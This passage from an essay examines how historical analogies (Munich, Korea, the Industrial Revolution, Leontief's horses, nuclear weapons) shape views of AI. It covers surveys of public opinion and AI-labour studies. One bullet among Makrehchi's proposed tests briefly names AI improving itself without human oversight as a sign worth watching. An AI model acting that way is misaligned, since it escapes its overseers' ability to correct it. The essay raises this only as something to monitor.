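These experiments concern the public, but leaders may choose a policy for other reasons and look for a comparison afterwards. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined this possibility in *Analogies at War* (1992), using documents and interviews about the American decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to South Vietnam in 1965.

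Khong argued that analogies help leaders define a situation, judge the stakes and find a remedy. They also help leaders assess whether the remedy will work, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. In decisions about Vietnam, the most important analogy was the Korean War. American forces had saved South Korea from a communist invasion, which suggested that intervention could work. But China had joined that war in 1950 after American troops advanced towards its border, so going too far seemed dangerous.

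Khong thought the Korean analogy explained why President Lyndon Johnson chose a middle course in Vietnam. Johnson sent troops and gradually increased the bombing, but he rejected harsher measures against the North that might have brought in China. The lesson of Munich, that giving in to aggression leads to worse aggression, could explain why he fought but not why he limited the war. Officials also used the Korean analogy in private, where they had no public to persuade.

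This is good evidence that the analogy was more than a slogan, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Officials have to persuade their colleagues as well as the public, so even an analogy in a secret memo can be a justification. Johnson could also have feared China because it had a large army on North Vietnam's border, without thinking of Korea.

The Korean War could support either side of the 1965 debate over Vietnam. The Rockefeller Foundation essay describes that debate as a choice between "more like Munich", which meant escalation, and "more like Korea", which meant a quagmire to avoid. In Khong's account, Korea mostly encouraged intervention. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the war, had told his colleagues that South Vietnam was not Korea, partly because it had no stable government. He preferred the comparison with the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954. Other officials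 replied that France had been weak and divided. They examined the differences more carefully when a comparison threatened their policy than when it supported it.

The evidence from later cases is also mixed. Spellman and Holyoak wrote that it was no great exaggeration to say that the United States "went to war over an analogy" in 1991, but their experiments tested how students understood the comparison, not how President Bush made his decision. Blair and colleagues cite research on Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, where earlier wars had led officials to expect air power to cost less than a ground invasion. This case is closer to evidence of reasoning, because the comparison helped officials choose between methods.

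In the Czech Republic, by contrast, a change of government did not fundamentally alter the country's approach to Russia and Ukraine, Tatarenko (2026) reports in *From Historical Arguments to Cost Calculations*. Politicians had previously defended that approach by recalling 1938, when Hitler took Czech territory, and 1968, when Soviet forces invaded. The public debate then shifted from history towards costs. Since the approach largely continued with less use of these comparisons, they were probably not the main reason for it.

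Public statements can't settle whether historical analogies shaped people's views of AI or only helped to justify them. Sam Altman worried about superhuman AI before OpenAI existed, so he didn't need the Manhattan Project to convince him that it was important. But the American commission that recommended a similar programme for AI may have taken more from the analogy, including the idea of how the government should organise the work. To apply Khong's method, a historian would need drafts and records of private discussions showing which options the members considered before they mentioned the Manhattan Project.

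### What is known about AI

Most evidence on how people think about AI comes from surveys. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like". Between May 2023 and August 2024 they collected 11,790 usable answers and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Only 0.5% called AI a thief.

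None of the 20 groups is a historical event. The nearest is "future shaper", at 5%, which includes a comparison with the arrival of smartphones. But the survey asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, and people don't normally explain how something works by naming the Industrial Revolution, so the result doesn't show that Americans rarely think of AI in historical terms. A question about how much AI will change society might have produced very different answers.

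People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors explained another 3%, and adding how warm, competent and human-like each answer made AI sound explained a further 6%, which left most of the variation unexplained.

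The survey can't show whether the metaphors caused the trust. Someone who has had good experiences with a chatbot may call it a friend because they already trust it. Cheng and colleagues say their data don't support causal conclusions. They do cite the crime experiments as evidence that metaphors can change behaviour, but the failed replications make that less certain.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey measured opinions before and after the audience heard arguments about AI risk. Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

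About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges up to 20 points wide, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept the same answer.

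Newcomers changed their estimates most often. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This would make sense if the experts already knew the arguments and the newcomers didn't, but ten people are too few to show how experts in general would respond.

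There was no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them already thought the risk was around 50% or higher. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question, though that question didn't include the assumption that companies would face little outside interference.

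We also can't tell from this result what historical comparisons contributed, because everyone in the audience heard the same long series of arguments, objections and answers. The survey itself included a comparison, in a question asking whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which mentions nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, but nobody saw a version without nuclear war, so we can't tell whether mentioning it affected the answers.

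Neither the metaphor survey nor the Harvard survey varied a historical comparison while keeping everything else the same. In an experiment, researchers could give everyone the same facts about AI, then compare AI to electricity for one group and to the atomic bomb for another. A third group would read an expert's argument with no historical comparison, since Blair and colleagues found that giving any good reason can persuade people. The researchers would ask how quickly people expected AI to change society, how dangerous they thought it was and which policies they supported.

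Such an experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.4-point shift in opinion, as in Blair and colleagues' experiments, if about half of one group supported the policy. Researchers should also question people again some weeks later, because a comparison that changes an answer only briefly may have little influence on how someone votes.

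## How to test whether a comparison holds

One can test a comparison by checking whether whatever produced the outcome in the source case is also present in the target. This is a better test than an audience's reaction, since people can believe a bad comparison or reject a good one. Philosophers of science and historians have each developed ways to check for shared causes.

### Hesse's two columns

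In her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse listed the features of the source case in one column and those of the target in another. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) repeats her simplest example, about whether there are people on the Moon. The Earth and the Moon are both round, which is a known likeness. The Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none, which is a known difference. The Earth has people, and the Moon's column has a question mark in that row.

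A projected inference replaces a question mark with an answer. Hesse thought this was acceptable only under three conditions:

- The two cases share some observable likenesses.
- In the source case, those likenesses have a causal connection to the feature in question.
- Nobody has shown that an essential part of that connection is missing from the target.

The argument about the Moon fails because being round doesn't produce people, while air, which people need, is missing.

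The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) considers these conditions too strict for science in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that they also shared a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between the 12 properties and the thirteenth. But he ended his argument with "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run such an experiment on the economy of 2040, so the causal condition is worth keeping for comparisons with history.

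Counting similarities doesn't show whether a comparison holds. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is weaker for Mars today than for early Mars, despite the added similarity. Gentner's theory isn't a test of truth either, because a neat system of relations can lead to a false conclusion.

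The philosopher Paul Bartha, building on Hesse's work, sets two requirements. The first, which he calls the prior association, is a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the conclusion. The second, the potential for generalization, is reason to think that the same kind of connection could exist in the target, with no critical difference to break it. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. Radioactivity, for example, matters to a conclusion about inspections but not to one about how dangerous AI is.

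An argument that meets both requirements makes its conclusion plausible, which may mean only that the conclusion deserves investigation. It doesn't provide a probability.

### Making the list before drawing the lesson

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for officials, after studying decisions in which American leaders had gone straight from a half-remembered precedent to a plan. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises their main exercise. Before discussing what to do, officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody mentions a precedent, they list how it resembles the present case and how it differs.

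May's rule of thumb, according to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, was to write the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draw a line down the middle, and list similarities on one side and differences on the other. He advised anyone who couldn't find at least three of each to consult a historian.

Neustadt and May also recommended betting on the expected outcome and asking what new evidence would change a presumption. That question is especially useful for AI because many people who compare AI with the past never say what would change their minds.

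Their main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but took seriously the objection that a surprise air strike on Cuba would resemble Pearl Harbor. Kennedy decided against the strike. The case illustrates the method well, but one success that the two professors chose themselves is weak evidence that the method improves decisions.

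The method also doesn't test whether the three likenesses and three differences are relevant. Hesse and Bartha supply the missing step, which is to cross out any that have no bearing on the conclusion.

### New jobs for old

Many people argue that new jobs will replace the old ones after AI, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. To test this comparison, we first need to know why it happened then. Machines made goods such as cloth much cheaper. Customers bought more cloth and spent some of the money they saved on other things. Producing those things involved tasks that machines couldn't do, so employers hired people to do them. Employers also needed people to run and repair the machines.

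| Feature | Industrial Revolution | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over paid tasks | Yes | Yes, in some office work |
| Lower prices leave customers with money for other things | Yes | Probably |
| Machines need people to guide them | Yes | Yes, but less than a year ago |
| What machines mainly replace | Strength and dexterity | Thinking |
| People do some of the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines | Yes | ? |
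| There is enough new work for people | Eventually | ? |

The conclusion in the last row depends on the row above it. Suppose machines take over 30 of a town's 100 jobs, and customers spend their savings on new services that would take 30 people to provide by hand. If machines can do 90% of that work, only three people get jobs. But the services become much cheaper, and if customers buy ten times as many, 30 people have work again. If machines can do 99% of the work, customers would have to buy 100 times as many to employ 30 people. If machines can do all of it, extra spending creates no jobs.

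The weak links that Jones expects to hold back growth would therefore help to keep people employed. Anyone confident about new jobs needs a reason to think such tasks will remain. The history of steam engines doesn't provide one, because a steam engine could not learn the job of the clerk who kept its accounts.

The claim about the past also needs correcting. On Allen's figures, British wages stagnated for decades, so many displaced workers never saw the good outcome. Shorter working hours also preserved some of the employment that people now credit to new jobs. Wassily Leontief's *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) reports that the average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. If people had gone on working 67 hours, employers would have needed 37% fewer of them for the same total hours. The week stopped shrinking after the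 Second World War and was still 41.8 hours in 1977.

### Leontief's horses

Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, thought that farm horses were a better guide to the future of workers than the Industrial Revolution was. He made the comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that the Industrial Revolution had made human labour more important because controlling complicated machines took more mental skill. He expected computers to replace those mental skills, as engines had replaced muscles. He therefore saw no more reason to assume that displaced workers would necessarily find other jobs than to assume that displaced horses would.

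Leontief thought workers could delay this by accepting lower pay, but only for a time. Suppose a horse ploughs one field a day and costs $1 to feed, while a tractor ploughs ten fields for $12. The horse is cheaper. If a better tractor can plough the ten fields for $8, the farmer keeps the horse only if it can live on less than 80 cents a day. If tractors keep improving and the cost falls to $3, the horse would have to live on less than 30 cents a day, which is too little to keep it alive.

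The horse comparison has to pass the same test as the one it is meant to replace. It has an obvious prior association, since employers stopped using horses once machines could do everything horses did for less money. The differences between people and horses are just as obvious, but they don't all matter equally:

- **People can learn new tasks.** This protects them only if there are tasks left that machines can't do more cheaply.
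- **People can vote.** Leontief stressed this himself, and joked that horses would have fared better if they could have joined a political party. Voters can demand shorter hours or public payments, which affects whether they have an income but not whether employers need them.
- **People are also customers.** Some will pay for a human nurse, teacher or musician because they want a human. No machine can meet that demand, however capable it becomes, so this difference could break the comparison. Nobody knows how many jobs it would support.

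Leontief made an exception for creative imagination, which he thought machines could not replace, though he added that relatively few people earn recognition for it. That exception looks weaker now that OpenAI credits its coding agent with helping to produce key insights for a new model.

Leontief's forecast did badly for a long time. Conversable Economist (2016), discussing an essay Leontief wrote in 1982, notes that he worried about American unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next. Instead it fell from almost 10% that year to 4% in 2000, while the number of people in work grew from about 100 million to 137 million. Computers took over many tasks in those years, but people could still move to others. This is evidence against Leontief's timing, but weaker evidence about machines that can also do those other tasks. Without a date, though, the horse comparison is as hard to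 refute as David's comparison with the dynamo.

### Evidence that would separate the two

Rising output per worker is popular evidence, but it can't distinguish between these comparisons, because it can occur whether machines make workers more useful or replace them. Leontief pointed out that the harvest divided by the number of horses rose as tractors replaced horses. If a farm grows 1,000 tonnes of grain with 100 horses, and tractors then replace 90 of them, the same harvest works out to 100 tonnes per horse instead of 10, even though the remaining horses are nearly useless.

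| What to measure | If new jobs replace old ones | If workers are like horses |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| People who lose jobs to AI | Most find similar pay within a few years | Most end up with lower pay or no work |
| New tasks that AI creates | People keep doing them | AI takes them over soon after they appear |
| Wages where AI is cheap and capable | Recover after a delay | Fall towards the cost of the AI |

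The early studies look mostly at employment and pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. About 8% of the workers had new tasks because of AI, which fits the optimistic comparison. But some of those tasks involved checking AI output, and better AI would need less checking.

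*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from the largest American payroll company. After generative AI spread, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze can't easily explain the result, though firms may also cut junior jobs first when business is uncertain.

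*Labor market impacts of AI*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI. It found tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people for exposed jobs.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that AI had already displaced workers on a large scale when the data were gathered. They aren't evidence that workers will find new jobs rather than be replaced as horses were, because either outcome could begin with little displacement. Railways increased the demand for horses for decades, because horses still had to haul goods to and from stations. Most of the data also predate AI agents that could finish tasks that take a person several hours.

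A better study would follow the young people whom software companies no longer hire, and record what they do and earn five years later. Researchers could also list the new tasks that appeared after 2022 and check every year how many of them AI has taken over. If AI has become much more capable by 2030 and people still do most of these tasks, the Industrial Revolution is the better guide. If AI can do each new task within a year or two, Leontief's comparison of workers to horses is the better guide.

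### Too few cases

Even a carefully tested comparison rests on very few historical cases. People still had work after both the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but if such transitions left people with work only half the time, there would still be a one in four chance that both did. Much of the economic data on the agricultural revolution is also close to guesswork, as Garfinkel argued.

Researchers in other fields have more past cases to compare. The Belfer Center describes a database of 350 financial crises over eight centuries, which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used to predict correctly that recovery from the 2008 crisis would be slow. It also describes a study of 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Even 16 cases are so few that the result depends on which ones the researchers include.

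Researchers can get more cases by studying smaller ones. In *Knowledge for Statecraft*, the political scientist Alexander George (1999) observed that Neustadt and May warned against relying on a single analogy but didn't explain how to draw a lesson from many. George compares many instances of the same problem to find the conditions under which a policy works. To study jobs, a researcher could compare weavers, typists and telephone operators. Leontief reports that handling a million long-distance calls took several thousand operators around 1950 and a few dozen by 1979.

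A study of past cases in which machines displaced workers could show how long those workers took to find new jobs, and which of them never did. But in every case the machine took over one occupation and left most others to people, so more such cases would not show what happens when a machine can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to.

Famous inventions are also a biased sample. People remember steam and electricity because they changed the world, and rarely bring up supersonic airliners or other inventions that disappointed their supporters. Suppose that contemporaries hailed 20 inventions as the start of a new age, and two of them were. Someone who studies only those two will learn a lot about how revolutions unfold, but won't learn that only 10% of the hailed inventions started one.

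The Belfer Center argues that any claim about causes requires asking what would have happened otherwise, but nobody can rerun the nineteenth century without steam engines. Millions of people emigrated from Britain during that century, for example. If many of them would have been unemployed at home, emigration deserves some of the credit that new jobs get for keeping unemployment down. Workers can't emigrate to escape a technology that is available everywhere.

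AI may also have no close precedent. According to Silberzahn and Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011), Neustadt and May thought there is always a past situation to draw on, provided that people understand how it differs from the present one. *Governing by looking back* (Brandstrom, Bynander and 't Hart, 2004) similarly argues that crises seem unique if we look at the physical events, but less so if we look at the challenges they create.

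Comparing AI with earlier machines works for some questions. Governments have often had to support towns or regions that lost their main industry, and it matters little to the people there whether the cause was a loom or a language model. The comparison doesn't work for predicting whether people will have any tasks left, because no earlier machine could learn almost any new task. Hatz is right that imperfect analogies can still be useful, but this one is imperfect in the respect that its conclusion depends on.

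### Several comparisons at once

Using several precedents is natural when no single one fits. *Another Munich crisis?*, an article in The Strategist, reports Neustadt and May's view that a wider range of analogies often leads to better thinking than fixating on one. Under philosophers' usual guidelines, several analogies also support a conclusion more strongly than one does.

Makrehchi's *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* uses nuclear technology as the model for AI's worst risks, the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work and production, and the last 50 years of computing for how it spreads and who controls it. Makrehchi concludes that governments can manage AI's typical effects with familiar tools but should prepare for rare and extreme ones. Using different precedents for different questions is sensible, because we can learn little about office jobs from nuclear history.

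The comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution and computing support different conclusions, so they don't strengthen one another. Together they can fit almost any outcome. The nuclear comparison fits if AI causes a catastrophe, the industrial one if it puts millions out of work before making everyone richer, and the computing one if it turns out like the smartphone. A forecast that no outcome could contradict doesn't help a government decide what to prepare for. Averaging the precedents doesn't solve this. The Rockefeller Foundation essay says that Munich and Korea were misleading guides to Vietnam in different ways, and that the truth was not a blend of the two.

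Makrehchi does propose five tests of whether AI is following the normal pattern of past technologies or breaking with it:

- whether simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform
- whether AI improves itself without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, or AI overwhelms them within months

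These are good things to watch, but they lack thresholds. For example, AI already speeds up AI research under human supervision, and the second test doesn't specify how much supervision is enough. The last test would also misclassify the Industrial Revolution. Makrehchi counts it as a change that institutions absorbed, but they took decades, not years, to do so.

People can combine several comparisons and still make a testable prediction if they assign numbers in advance. Suppose someone gives computing a weight of 50% as a guide to AI's effect on jobs, the Industrial Revolution 30% and horses 20%. They then estimate the chance of a large fall in employment by 2031 under each comparison, say 5%, 20% and 60%. Multiplying each estimate by its weight and adding the results gives an overall chance of about 20%.

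If employment holds up, each comparison should gain or lose weight according to how strongly it suggested that result. The new weights are about 60%, 30% and 10%, with the weight on the comparison with horses falling by half. If employment does fall sharply, that comparison's weight rises to almost 60%. The starting weights are guesses, and two people may choose very different ones. But if they agree on what each comparison implies, the same evidence will move their weights on the comparison with horses in the same direction.
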